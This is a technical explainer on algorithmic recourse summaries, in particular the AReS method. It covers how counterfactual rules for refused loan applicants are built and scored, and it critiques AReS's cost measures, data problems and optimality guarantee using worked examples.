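# Algorithmic recourse summaries: short sets of rules that say what people must change to get a different classifier decision

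## What a recourse summary is and whom it is for

A recourse summary is a short list of rules about people whom a computer model has turned down. Each rule names a group of these people, their situation, and the change that would get them approved. Researchers have built such summaries for models that score credit, inform bail decisions and predict reoffending, though lending is the usual example.

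The model is a classifier, a program that uses facts about a person, called features, to sort them into one of two classes, here approval or refusal. The features include income, debt and years in the current job. Training on past loans sets the weights the classifier uses to turn features into a score, and applicants who score above a threshold get the loan. The people in a dataset whom the classifier refuses are its affected population. If it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, the affected population is the other 300, and a recourse summary describes only them.

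### Explaining one refusal

Recourse summaries grew out of explanations for single applicants. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling a refused person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They called this a counterfactual explanation and intended it to help the person understand the decision, provide grounds for contesting it, and show what to change before applying again. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe it as the answer to a "why not" question, whereas a list of reasons answers a "why" question. The applicant does not have to follow the classifier's arithmetic, which would be difficult even for the small neural network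 that Wachter and colleagues used for illustration, because it has 941 weights.

To compute such an explanation, they search for the altered applicant x' that minimises

λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here x is the applicant's actual data, x' is the altered data, and f(x') is the score that the fixed classifier gives to x'. The first term is the squared difference between that score and the target score, y'. The second term, d(x, x'), is the distance between the actual and altered data. Leaving the data unchanged makes the distance zero but misses the target. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts. In practice, a computer solves for x', then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

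Which change counts as smallest depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half of all people fall, and adding up the results. If this deviation is £10,000 for income and four years for time at the current address, a £15,000 rise in income counts as 1.5 and four more years at the address count as 1. Minimising this sum tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the resulting sentence short.

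One study tried several distances on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. With plain squared distance, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4 to a student who had 2.7. With the distance the study recommends, the search left earlier grades alone. It changed only the exam score for three white students, but for two black students it also changed their race to white.

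### Changes a person can carry out

No student can act on that last explanation. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) restrict the search to actionable changes. They sort features by what a person can do about them. Age is immutable. Holding a doctorate is conditionally immutable, since a person can gain one but not lose it. Marital status can change, but they list it among the features that should not be treated as actionable. Recourse, in this sense, is a change that the person can make and that turns the refusal into an approval.

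They also replace raw distance with a shift in rank. Let Q(v) be the share of the population whose value on a feature is v or lower. The cost of a change is then the largest shift in Q that it demands on any one feature:

cost = max over features j of |Q(new value of j) − Q(old value of j)|

If an applicant must climb from the 40th to the 55th percentile of income and drop from the 70th to the 60th percentile of debt, the cost is 0.15, the larger of the two shifts. If the lowest possible cost is 0.25, every route to approval moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. Ustun and colleagues recommend this measure for audits. For advice to individuals, they prefer a measure based on logarithms, which gives more weight to progress near the top of a distribution. Under that measure, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile has about six and a half times the cost of moving from the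 50th to the 55th. By default, both measures assume that a percentile of income is as hard to shift as a percentile of any other feature, but an expert can reweight them.

Their method works for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. For each actionable feature, they list the permitted new values and attach an on/off switch to each. The switched-on changes must together raise a refused applicant's score by at least the amount it falls short of the threshold. Finding the easiest combination is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. In their experiments, a standard solver took less than a tenth of a second per person and returned either the easiest change or a proof that no permitted change works. Such a proof shows that the person has a fixed prediction, a decision they cannot alter. For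 non-linear classifiers, one can substitute a local linear approximation, but the method can then no longer prove that a prediction is fixed.

Ustun and colleagues produce a list of alternative changes, which they call a flipset, by rerunning the solver and each time excluding the combination of features it has just used. To get approved, one person whom their most accurate credit model refused could raise the latest card payment from $0 to $790, have a zero balance in four of the past six months instead of one, or pay $515 and have a zero balance in two of those months.

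### From one person to a population

An auditor who checks a lending model before the bank uses it instead asks whether the model makes approval harder to reach for some groups than for others. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, call such a difference a recourse bias, and point out that one person's explanation may suggest no bias even when the model is biased overall. The law-school network is an example. An auditor who pulled the file of any of the three white students would have read a sentence about exam scores and nothing about race. Wachter and colleagues warn against inferring from such an explanation that the decision did not depend on race. A counterfactual explanation that changes race proves that the decision depended on it, but the decision may depend on race even when the explanation leaves it unchanged. They expected large-scale statistics to be the better tool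 for finding systematic bias.

The auditor could instead compute an explanation for everyone. Ustun and colleagues did this for two credit models, one trained on 112,500 people and the other on the same people except those under 35. They set both models to approve one in ten applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second, and the gap was smaller at other ages. An auditor could not have seen this from a single refusal letter. But a distribution of costs shows only how much people must change, not what they must change, and reading thousands of flipsets to find out is impractical. Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024) similarly object in *GLANCE* that a full collection of individual explanations covers everybody but loses the interpretability that an overview is meant to provide.

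Averaging the individual changes within each group, the obvious shortcut, can produce a badly misleading summary. Suppose a classifier approves anyone with an income of at least $30,000 and debts of at most $5,000, and it has refused a group of ten people. On average, they need to raise their income by $3,000 and cut their debt by $2,000.

| | Income | Debt | Change needed | Result of the average change |
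|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five applicants | $40,000 | $9,000 | Cut debt by $4,000 | Debt of $7,000: refused |
| Five applicants | $24,000 | $3,000 | Raise income by $6,000 | Income of $27,000: refused |

The average change neither describes nor helps any of the ten people. With a linear classifier, a gain in income can offset a debt, so the average change may move some people across the decision boundary. Even then, an auditor who read it would believe that the whole group has trouble with both income and debt, when each member has trouble with only one.

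In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) built a bail model that required people who were not Caucasian to change twice as many features as Caucasians. They then computed changes for individuals and averaged them by subgroup, but the averages gave an incorrect and misleading picture of the model. Some of the error may have come from the individual changes themselves, which were based on linear approximations.

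Averaging the costs instead of the changes causes a similar problem. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose model has passed over ten employees for promotion, five from each of two racial groups. The mean cost of recourse is 2 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, so the second seems worse off. But its mean is higher only because one member faces a cost of 6, while the other four face costs of 2 or less. If nobody can realistically manage more than 2, four of the five in the second group have recourse and only three of the five in the first, so the first group is worse off. The paper also describes a difference that no comparison of costs would reveal. Within one part of the workforce, the two groups face identical costs, but members of one need more valuable projects and members of the other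 need to work faster. A training scheme that improved only one of these would help most of one group and nobody in the other.

### Groups, situations and changes

A recourse summary states a separate change for each group. In the form that Rawal and Lakkaraju introduced with their method, Actionable Recourse Summaries (AReS), every rule is a triple (q, c, c'), meaning that people in group q whose situation is c should change it to c'. The outer condition q is called the subgroup descriptor. In one triple that AReS produced for a credit-scoring network, q is "men who are not foreign workers", c is "missed payments and critical loans", and c' is "missed payments and no critical loans". Men in this group who have missed payments and hold critical loans should therefore clear the critical loans. Missed payments appear in both c and c' because the rule applies only to people who have missed payments,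 and that part of their situation does not need to change.

If the conditions of a triple list every feature of one particular applicant, the triple is an ordinary counterfactual explanation. At the other extreme is a single piece of advice that fits everybody, which Amgoud and Cooper prove no method can guarantee. They require an explanation that always exists, is not empty, is the same for everyone who received the same decision, and names only values that the person does not already have. For some classifiers, no explanation can meet all these requirements. If every possible value of every feature occurs among the refused, some refused person already has whatever the shared advice recommends. A summary avoids this problem by giving different groups different rules.

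Most research is still about explaining single decisions. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 14 methods, of which ten explain single decisions, two describe a whole population and two work group by group.

### The auditor and the refused person

Rawal and Lakkaraju wrote for people who must decide whether a model is fit for use. They argued that existing tools could help individuals once a model was in use but could not help anyone judge it beforehand. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) likewise takes the intended user of AReS to be a model developer. These readers need an accurate description of the whole affected population in few enough rules to take in. The changes must also be close to the easiest available for each group. As Ley and colleagues show, a summary that includes an easy change for one group but misses an equally easy one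 for another will suggest a bias that does not exist, and the same kind of error can hide a real bias.

The refused person needs a change that works in her own case and that she can carry out, preferably with several to choose from, rather than an overview of the whole model. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*. They write that explanations for groups help to analyse a model and its fairness, while a range of options makes it more likely that one of them is practical for a given user. She also needs to know what must stay the same. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that a person can follow a flipset exactly and still fail because she unknowingly changed a feature that it does not show. Where the law requires a lender to give reasons for a refusal, the letter could include this information too.

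Another triple from the same credit-scoring summary shows how much the two readers' needs can differ. For unmarried women who do not own a house, it prescribes being married and owning a house. An auditor learns from it that marital status may be affecting how this model treats women. It is useless as advice to a woman who has just been refused a loan, and a bank that sent it to her would risk getting into trouble.

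The conflict persists even when every change is reasonable. Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues give an example with two refused applicants, each of whom has a different easiest change. A summary limited to one change can state the easiest one that works for both, though it isn't the best option for either. Or it can state the change that suits the second applicant, which is easier but doesn't work for the first. An auditor might reasonably accept either summary as a description of the model, but the first applicant would have to do more than necessary under the shared change and would get no help from the other.

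## Actionable Recourse Summaries: triples of conditions and how they are scored

Each of the three conditions in an AReS triple (q, c, c') is one or more tests linked by "and". A test compares a feature with a value using =, ≥ or ≤, as in "age ≥ 50" or "owns a house = no". Rawal and Lakkaraju require c and c' to use exactly the same features and to differ in at least one value or comparison sign. "Savings = low" can therefore lead to "savings = medium" but not to "income ≥ $40,000", which would give a target for income without a starting point.

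Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022), in *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, rebuilt the method at J.P. Morgan and added a third requirement, that q and c have no features in common. Without this requirement, "sex = female" could appear in both, and the rule could prescribe a change of sex. The requirement also ensures that people stay in their group when they follow its rules.

The triples form two levels. Each subgroup descriptor q serves as a heading, and under it are one or more pairs of c and c', in no particular order. A reviewer of Rawal and Lakkaraju's paper asked why there should be two levels and not one, or three. A person has to satisfy both q and c for a rule to apply, so moving the tests in q into c and c' would produce a one-level rule for the same people with the same change. The second level therefore doesn't let a summary express anything more, but it helps an auditor set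 up the comparison she wants. A loan manager worried about foreign workers can restrict the headings to that feature and then read the rules for foreign workers beside the rules for everybody else. If she names no features, the program chooses the headings.

### The German Credit summary

Rawal and Lakkaraju published one complete summary of a credit model, a three-layer neural network they trained on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants labeled as good or bad customers. The summary has three headings with two rules under each. The table leaves out the parts of c' that repeat c.

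| Group (q) | Present situation (c) | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Men, not foreign workers | Missed payments, critical loans | No critical loans |
| Men, not foreign workers | Unemployed, critical loans, no guarantor | No critical loans; a guarantor |
| Men, foreign workers | No skilled job, at most 1 year in the job | A skilled job; at least 4 years in the job |
| Men, foreign workers | Unemployed, no guarantor, no co-applicant | Employment; a guarantor; a co-applicant |
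| Women | Unmarried, no house | Marriage; a house |
| Women | Employed, with a guarantor, no co-applicant | A co-applicant |

An auditor would probably start with the two rules for unemployed men. Those who are not foreign workers can stay unemployed if they clear their critical loans and find a guarantor. Foreign workers need a job, a guarantor and a co-applicant. This difference justifies a closer look at the network's decisions about foreign workers, but it does not prove a recourse bias. Only the first rule is limited to men with critical loans, and either group may have an easier route that the summary leaves out.

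The rule about marriage changes two features at once, so an auditor cannot tell whether the network responds to the marriage, the house or only the combination. To find out, she would have to change one feature at a time and run the network again. The men's rules don't mention marriage, but the network may still use it for men. Rawal and Lakkaraju recommend printing each rule's accuracy beside it, which would at least show how reliable the rule is, but their published example doesn't include these figures.

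The rule for foreign workers in unskilled jobs sounds more reasonable than the marriage rule, but it is nearly as useless as advice. The dataset records years with the current employer, so a man who finds skilled work at another firm starts again from zero and must wait at least four years before he reapplies. By then he will be older and his savings and debts will probably have changed too, but the check on the rule changes only the features the rule names.

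An analyst could prevent such advice by removing marriage and length of employment from the features that c and c' may use. This would be sensible for a summary meant for applicants, but the auditor would lose a clue that marital status may matter.

The headings are unreliable because the data behind them contains coding errors. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, reports severe coding errors in the version that researchers commonly use. Single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data behind fairness research, calls experiments that extract sex from this dataset "noisy at best". The older version also reverses the labels for foreign workers. Rawal and Lakkaraju cite the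 repository as of 2017, before the correction. Their summary may still describe the network accurately, since the network learned from the same columns, but the people under "women" may include single men, and those under "foreign workers" may be the applicants who were not foreign workers. The summary is best read as an illustration of the format, not as evidence about any bank.

### Which change a person receives

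Someone who matches exactly one rule receives the change in that rule, and anyone who matches none receives no recommendation. If several rules match, AReS assigns the one most likely to work, which it estimates from the share of matching people for whom the rule works.

Suppose an unmarried woman has a job and a guarantor but no house or co-applicant. She matches both of the rules for women. If the marriage rule works for 80% of the women who match it and the co-applicant rule for 75%, AReS assigns her the marriage rule, which requires her to marry and get a house, although finding a co-applicant is much easier and might well have been enough. AReS ignores how difficult the changes are when it chooses between rules. It also relies on an average, so she may receive a rule that fails in her case when the other would have worked. Running the classifier on both changes would show whether each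 works for her, and Rawal and Lakkaraju allow for other ways of breaking ties.

In the paper's experiments, only 0.5% to 1.5% of people matched more than one rule. The scoring still has to handle these overlaps, and its method is slightly odd.

### Scoring the rules by people

Suppose a classifier has refused 100 applicants, and a summary offers them three rules.

| Rule | Group | Change | Matches | Works for | Rule accuracy |
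|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not a foreign worker | Missed payments: yes → no | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| B | Foreign worker | Savings: low → one band higher | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| C | Not a foreign worker | Years in job: ≤ 1 → ≥ 4 | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Ten people match both A and C. Of the ten who match only C, the rule works for six.

Cover is the number of refused people who match at least one rule, including people for whom the rule fails. Here it is 50 + 30 + 20 − 10 = 90, so coverage is 90%.

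For failures, Rawal and Lakkaraju define incorrectrecourse:

incorrectrecourse = sum over all rules of the number of refused people who match the rule and whom the classifier would still refuse after the change

A fails for 10 people, B for 15 and C for 8, which makes 33.

Recourse accuracy depends on which rule each person receives. The ten people who match both A and C receive A, because its success rate of 80% is higher than C's 60%. All 50 people who match A therefore receive it, and it works for 40 of them. B works for 15. Only the ten people who match nothing else receive C, and it works for six of them. So 40 + 15 + 6 = 61 people would get approved, which makes recourse accuracy 61% and recourse loss 39%. The remaining 39 people are the ten whom no rule matches and the 29 who follow a rule but still don't get approved.

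So 29 people follow a rule without getting the loan, but incorrectrecourse is 33. The difference comes from the ten people who match both A and C. C works for 12 people, six of whom match only C, so it works for six of these ten and fails for the other four. The formula counts those four as failures of C even though they don't receive C. If A also fails for one of them, the formula counts her twice. If A works for her, it still counts her once as a failure, although she would get her loan. Rawal and Lakkaraju's verbal definition, the number of people for whom acting on the prescribed recourse fails, would give 29.

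Because the reported overlap is small, the two versions will usually be close, and the extra penalty discourages redundant rules. But incorrectrecourse can count one person several times and leaves out everyone who matches no rule, so dividing it by the number of refused people does not give the share whom the summary fails.

An empty summary has an incorrectrecourse of zero, and adding a rule can never reduce it. In the example, dropping rule B lowers incorrectrecourse from 33 to 18, even though recourse accuracy also falls, from 61% to 46%. Cover balances this, since dropping B also reduces cover from 90 to 60. AReS searches for a set of rules that does well on a weighted combination of these measures and the costs below.

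The balance between cover and incorrectrecourse depends on their weights. If a rule matches 30 people whom no other rule reaches and works for none of them, it adds 30 to both terms. With equal weights, these cancel out, and only the rule's costs lower the score. If cover has the larger weight, the rule can improve the score even though it helps no one. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that valuing coverage far above correctness can lead to spurious recourses.

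Recourse accuracy doesn't have this defect, but it also depends on how one treats overlaps. Ley and colleagues (2022) state that adding a rule cannot lower it, because a new rule doesn't invalidate an old one. This is true if a person counts as helped whenever any matching rule works for her. Counted that way, recourse accuracy in the example is between 61% and 67%, depending on how many of the six people C would help in the overlap are not helped by A. Under the AReS tie-break, a new rule can lower recourse accuracy. If its average is better than an older rule's, it takes over everyone both rules cover, including people for whom only the older rule worked.

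Low coverage makes it hard for an auditor to compare groups. Among the 90 people whom a rule matches, the summary works for 15 of 30 foreign workers (50%) and 46 of the 60 others (77%). The gap across all 100 people depends on how many of the ten unmatched people are foreign workers. If all of them are, the summary works for 15 of 40 foreign workers (38%), and the gap widens to 39 percentage points. If none are, it works for 46 of the 70 others (66%), and the gap shrinks to 16 points. In *GLOBE-CE*, Ley and colleagues therefore want a summary to have the highest possible coverage. (They define coverage as the share of people whose decision changes, which is 61% for this summary, not 90%.) Even if the rules matched everyone, the gap might come from a badly chosen rule B rather than a classifier that is harsher on foreign workers, because another change might have worked for most of them.

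### Scoring the rules by cost and length

AReS has two measures of cost. For featurecost, each feature has a fixed score for how hard it is to change, and the measure is the total score of the features that each rule changes, summed over all rules. Featurechange is the sum of the sizes of the changes. A switch from one category to another counts as 1. Numerical features must be divided into bands, and each step to a neighbouring band counts as 1.

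If each feature in the example counts as 1, featurecost is 3. Going from at most one year in a job to at least four takes two steps, so featurechange is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. This result depends on how the analyst draws the bands, since narrower bands would turn the same change into more steps. Categories are treated even more crudely. In the German Credit summary, getting married and finding a guarantor each count as 1.

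Reviewers asked why Rawal and Lakkaraju needed two measures when most earlier work had one. One measure depends on which features change and the other on how far they change, and the user can weight them separately. But because the two are added up separately, once a rule changes a feature, each further band adds the same amount whatever the feature is. Three extra bands of income count as much as three extra bands of savings, even if income is far harder to change. A single measure that multiplied the difficulty of changing a feature by the distance would avoid this. One of the reviewers also argued that measuring difficulty makes sense only with an account of how features affect each other. For example, if someone moves into a skilled job, her income may rise without further effort, and neither measure accounts for this.

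A more serious problem is that both measures add up changes across rules without counting how many people each rule applies to. Adding a step to rule A would affect 50 people and adding one to rule C would affect only ten, but featurechange would rise by 1 in either case. The measures therefore don't steer the search toward the easiest change for the largest group.

The totals are also a poor way to compare groups. Suppose a summary has four rules for women that each change one feature, and one rule for men that changes three. If each change counts as 1, featurecost is 4 for the women and 3 for the men, even though each man has to change three features and each woman only one. The women's total is higher only because the summary has more rules for them.

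When Rawal and Lakkaraju test their summaries, they therefore report a different figure, the mean feature cost per person. It covers only people for whom the prescribed change works. Applying the same kind of average to the steps in the example gives

(40 × 1 + 15 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 61 = 1.10

This is the better number for an auditor, but it needs to be read together with recourse accuracy, because a summary can have a low average if it leaves out the hard cases. For example, deleting rule C would lower the average to exactly 1, but six people would lose their only route to a loan.

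Three further measures describe how much there is to read. Size is the number of triples, numrsets is the number of different subgroup descriptors, and maxwidth is the largest number of tests in q and c combined in any one triple. For the example they are 3, 2 and 2. For the German Credit summary they are 6, 3 and 5. Its maxwidth is 5 because the rules for unemployed men have two tests in the heading and three below it. AReS limits these measures but doesn't include them in the score. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju allowed at most 20 triples, ten descriptors and seven tests per triple.

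### Learning the price of a feature

Where do the prices for featurecost come from? Hardly anyone can say how many times harder it is to raise an income than to open a bank account, but most people can say which of the two is harder. Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore ask experts to compare features in pairs and turn the answers into prices with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives every feature i a number βᵢ and assumes that the probability of an expert calling feature i harder to change than feature j is

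pᵢⱼ = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Each feature's β measures how hard it is to change. Suppose 75 of 100 experts say that years in a job are harder to change than savings. The odds are 3 to 1, so the two values of β differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. If β is 1 for savings, it is 2.10 for years in a job. Suppose also that the odds are 2 to 1 that an expert calls savings harder to change than missed payments. Then β for missed payments is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, and the featurecost of the three rules in the example is 3.41. The model can also estimate comparisons that nobody has made. The odds for years in a job against missed payments should be 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, so about 86% of experts should call years in a job harder to change.

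However, the comparisons determine only the differences between costs, while featurecost adds up the costs themselves. With the figures above, changing both missed payments and savings costs 1.31, less than the 2.10 for years in a job. Adding 1 to all three costs leaves every comparison the same, but the two easy changes then cost 3.31 together and the hard one costs 3.10, so the order reverses. The survey alone therefore cannot settle whether two easy changes are better than one hard change. That depends on where the zero of the scale lies, which the analyst has to fix by some other assumption.

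In their published experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated experts' answers by drawing a random probability for each pair of features. A reviewer rightly objected that this left a critical part of the evaluation missing. Random probabilities can show that the search works with whatever difficulty estimates it receives, but not that those estimates match what people find difficult.

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, returned to the method. In the newer paper β stands for how easy a feature is to change, and the price is −β, so anyone who combines the two papers has to watch the sign. They also prove that a mere ranking of features is not enough to choose between changes. In their example, a 28-year-old has applied for $12,000 and could get approved in one of two ways:

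- ask for $10,000 instead and wait until the age of 31
- move from the city to a suburb and raise a monthly income of $2,000 to $3,000.

Suppose the loan amount is the easiest of the four features to change, then address, then income, then age. If their values of e^β are 10, 3, 2 and 1, the model gives a probability of 0.55 that the first option is easier. If they are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the ranking is the same, but the probability falls to 0.32 and the second option wins. (The probability is the average over the four pairs that take one feature from each option.)

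In this example, one feature cost is zero and the rest are negative. If an analyst used them directly in featurecost, a rule would get a lower total the more features it changed. The analyst would therefore have to shift the scale first, with the consequences described above.

The 2024 paper also changes what people compare, because asking whether race or national origin is harder to change produces meaningless answers. Rawal and Lakkaraju propose showing people two complete sets of changes and asking which is easier. If someone prefers the first, the method records every feature in it as easier to change than every feature in the second, and gives each inferred comparison a correspondingly small weight. In simulations with 20 features, the method recovered the values of β that had generated the answers. However, those answers came from a program that followed the model's own assumptions,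 which made the test much easier than a survey would be, and Rawal and Lakkaraju have no proof that the method must work.

### One set of prices for everybody

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the method with 41 participants, who were asked to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan. The study used an invented loan dataset with five features. In a first interview, each participant chose between two sets of changes in 25 cases, and the researchers fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. In a second interview, each participant chose between the options in 15 new pairs. One option had the smaller total change when all features counted equally, and the other had the smaller total when each change was multiplied by the weight estimated for that feature from the person's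 earlier choices. Participants chose the second option 80.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Shared difficulty scores did much worse. In a pilot with 20 online workers, the researchers set one list of scores themselves, and participants chose the option that the list rated easier in only 36% of cases. For the first interview of the main study, they made a new shared ranking from the pilot results. Most participants agreed with it between 40% and 60% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. People differ in how they rank the features. In the pilot, one participant ranked credit score second of the five and another ranked it last.

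The loans were imaginary, and the researchers recruited many of the 41 participants through university mailing lists and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real borrowers. The contrast is still large enough to matter for AReS, which applies a single set of ratings of how hard each change is to the whole affected population. An auditor can defend that choice because she needs a common scale to compare groups. But a refused applicant has no need to compare groups, and the change rated easiest on that scale may be one of the hardest for her.

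Choudhury and colleagues also found that people limit how much they are willing to change. The researchers increased each participant's preferred change step by step until the participant gave it up. One would not consider any credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of punctual payments. Another ruled out raising income by more than 20%, since that would mean finding a different job. Featurechange ignores such limits because it counts each band the same as the one before it. It therefore penalizes a change that an applicant would never attempt only slightly more than one she could manage.

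## How the rules are chosen, what the guarantee is worth, and the first results

Before AReS scores any rules, it draws candidates from the applicants' own data. *Interpretable and Interactive Summaries of Actionable Recourses* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020), the revised version of the paper that introduced AReS, uses apriori, a 1994 algorithm best known for finding products that shoppers often buy together. In loan data, it finds combinations of conditions that many applicants meet, such as "foreign worker = yes and savings = low".

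### From applicants to candidate rules

The analyst first divides numerical features into bands and sets a support threshold, the smallest share of people who must satisfy a condition for it to count as common. The apriori algorithm counts how many people satisfy each condition and discards those below the threshold. It joins the remaining conditions into pairs, counts again, and moves on to larger combinations. This is much quicker than checking every combination, because no combination can be more common than its rarest condition. If only three applicants have a guarantor and the threshold amounts to five people, apriori never has to count the applicants who have both a guarantor and a house.

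Rawal and Lakkaraju set the threshold at 1%. They built their German Credit summaries from 500 applicants, so a condition had to hold for at least five of them.

Every condition on the resulting list can serve as a group q, a situation c or a target c'. AReS tries all combinations of three conditions and keeps the valid triples. (The paper's formula gives each rule only two conditions, but Ley and colleagues confirmed with Rawal and Lakkaraju that there should be three.) Many combinations are useless, such as the one with "sex = female" in all three places. A list of n conditions has n³ combinations. With a threshold of 22%, Ley and colleagues got 119,708 valid triples from German Credit, and a threshold of 1% lets in many more conditions.

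Because the targets come from the same list, AReS recommends only conditions that at least 1% of people already meet. This excludes targets that nobody reaches. But a group smaller than the threshold cannot have its own heading, so an auditor worried about a very small minority has to lower the threshold. Ley and colleagues also expect that if a model approves hardly anyone, the common conditions will mostly describe people it refuses, and the pool may have to be enormous before it contains changes that work.

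### Choosing from the pool

AReS looks for the set of rules with the highest score, where

score = λ₁(U₁ − incorrectrecourse) + λ₂ cover + λ₃(U₃ − featurecost) + λ₄(U₄ − featurechange)

The four λs are weights, and the three Us are constants large enough to keep each bracket from going below zero. The Us don't affect which set scores highest, but they matter for the guarantee discussed below. The set can have at most 20 rules, ten groups and seven tests per rule.

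This kind of score comes from BETA, an earlier method that Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017) presented in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*. BETA's rules give the classifier's decision for a group, while those of AReS give a change the group could make to get a different one. BETA also deducts points when rules overlap or when a feature appears both in a heading and in a rule below it. AReS has neither deduction, so an analyst who wants to ban shared features, as Ley and colleagues did, must do so when building the pool.

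In the earlier example with 100 refused applicants, suppose that all four weights are 1 and that every feature costs 1 to change. Adding the three rules one at a time changes the score as follows.

| Rule added | Failures | Newly covered | Feature cost | Steps | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +50 | −1 | −1 | +38 |
| B, after A | −15 | +30 | −1 | −1 | +13 |
| C, after A and B | −8 | +10 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

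AReS therefore leaves C out, although including it would raise recourse accuracy from 55% to 61%. If the analyst sets the weight on coverage to 2 instead of 1, C's ten newly covered people count for 20, and C adds 9 to the score. AReS then includes C, which gives six people a route to a loan.

With all weights at 1, adding C to an empty summary would have raised the score by 9, because all 20 people who match it would have been newly covered. Added after A, C covers only 10 new people and lowers the score. The score is submodular, which means that a rule never adds more to a set of rules than it would add to any subset of that set. Only cover has these diminishing returns, since a rule changes the other three terms by the same amount whatever the set already contains. This is probably why incorrectrecourse counts a rule's failures even among people who receive a different rule. If it counted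 failures only among people who receive the rule, a new rule could change who receives the old ones, and the term would no longer be a simple sum.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore use a local search from *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints* (Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2009). The search starts with the best single rule and changes the set step by step. Each step either deletes a rule or adds one while dropping at most as many others as there are limits. Each step must also raise the score by a minimum factor, because otherwise the search might make exponentially many tiny improvements.

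When no change helps, the algorithm sets the selected rules aside and searches the rest of the pool in the same way. With three limits, it runs four rounds and returns the best result. In the example, the first round starts with A, adds B and stops. If C had been in the set before A, the search would have deleted C once A was added. Ley and colleagues omit the extra rounds and the multiple swaps from their own version because neither noticeably improved the summaries.

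### Setting the weights

To set the weights, Rawal and Lakkaraju keep back 5% of the dataset. All four weights start at 100, which is equivalent to starting at 1, since only their ratios matter. They then lower one weight at a time until the resulting summary fails one of these conditions on the people they kept back:

- at least 95% of people match a rule
- at most 2% match more than one
- the prescribed change fails for at most 15% of those whom the classifier refused.

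An auditor can discuss conditions like these more easily than the weights. But 5% of German Credit is only 50 people. If a model refuses 30% of them, the share of bad customers in the data, the third condition depends on 15 people. It allows at most two failures, so one applicant's result can determine where the tuning stops.

Rawal and Lakkaraju don't explain what to do if the starting weights already fail a condition, as they would in the example, where A and B together match only 80% of the refused. Something similar probably happened with the random forest they trained on German Credit, for which recourse accuracy was only 39.87%. If that summary matched 95% of the refused, its advice failed for at least 55% of the refused, and if its advice failed for no more than 15% of the refused, it matched at most 55%. They don't report the coverage, so readers can't tell which condition the summary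 missed.

### What the guarantee covers

The paper's abstract advertises "optimality guarantees on recourse correctness". These rest on a theorem by Lee and colleagues about their search. If the score is submodular and never negative, and each of k limits is a matroid (a technical condition explained below), the result reaches at least this fraction of the best possible score:

ρ = 1 / (k + 2 + 1/k + δ)

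Here δ is a small positive number. With three limits, ρ is just under 3/16, or 18.75%. Rawal and Lakkaraju state that if every refused person has recourse, AReS gives a failing change to at most a share 1 − ρ of them. They don't calculate this share, but with three limits the bound allows about 81% of refused people to receive a change that fails.

A better algorithm would not make the bound much more useful. The limit on tests per rule applies to each rule separately, so an analyst can enforce it while building the pool, as Ley and colleagues do. This leaves two limits, and the theorem then allows a shortfall of up to 78% from the best possible score. For a single limit, *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) cites a later method by Feldman, Naor and Schwarz with a ratio of 1/e, which would still allow a 63% shortfall. Lee and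 colleagues also cite a proof that for submodular scores in general, even without limits, beating a ratio of 1/2 takes an exponential number of evaluations. So a bound of this kind could hardly reduce the allowed shortfall below 50%.

The derivation has further problems, which neither the paper nor its published reviews discuss. One reviewer wrote that the proofs appeared correct, and another had not checked all of them. Anyone can verify these problems with the 100 applicants.

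To reach the bound, Rawal and Lakkaraju set the weights on coverage and on both costs to zero. The score then depends only on avoiding failures. An empty summary has no failures, so it gets the best possible score and satisfies the theorem, even though it tells no one what to change.

The last step of the proof also assumes that the summary has only one rule. With the 20 rules that the experiments allow, the same steps give a bound 20 times as high, about 1,625 failures among 100 people. This bound excludes very little, because 20 rules cannot produce more than 2,000 failures even if every rule matches everyone and always fails.

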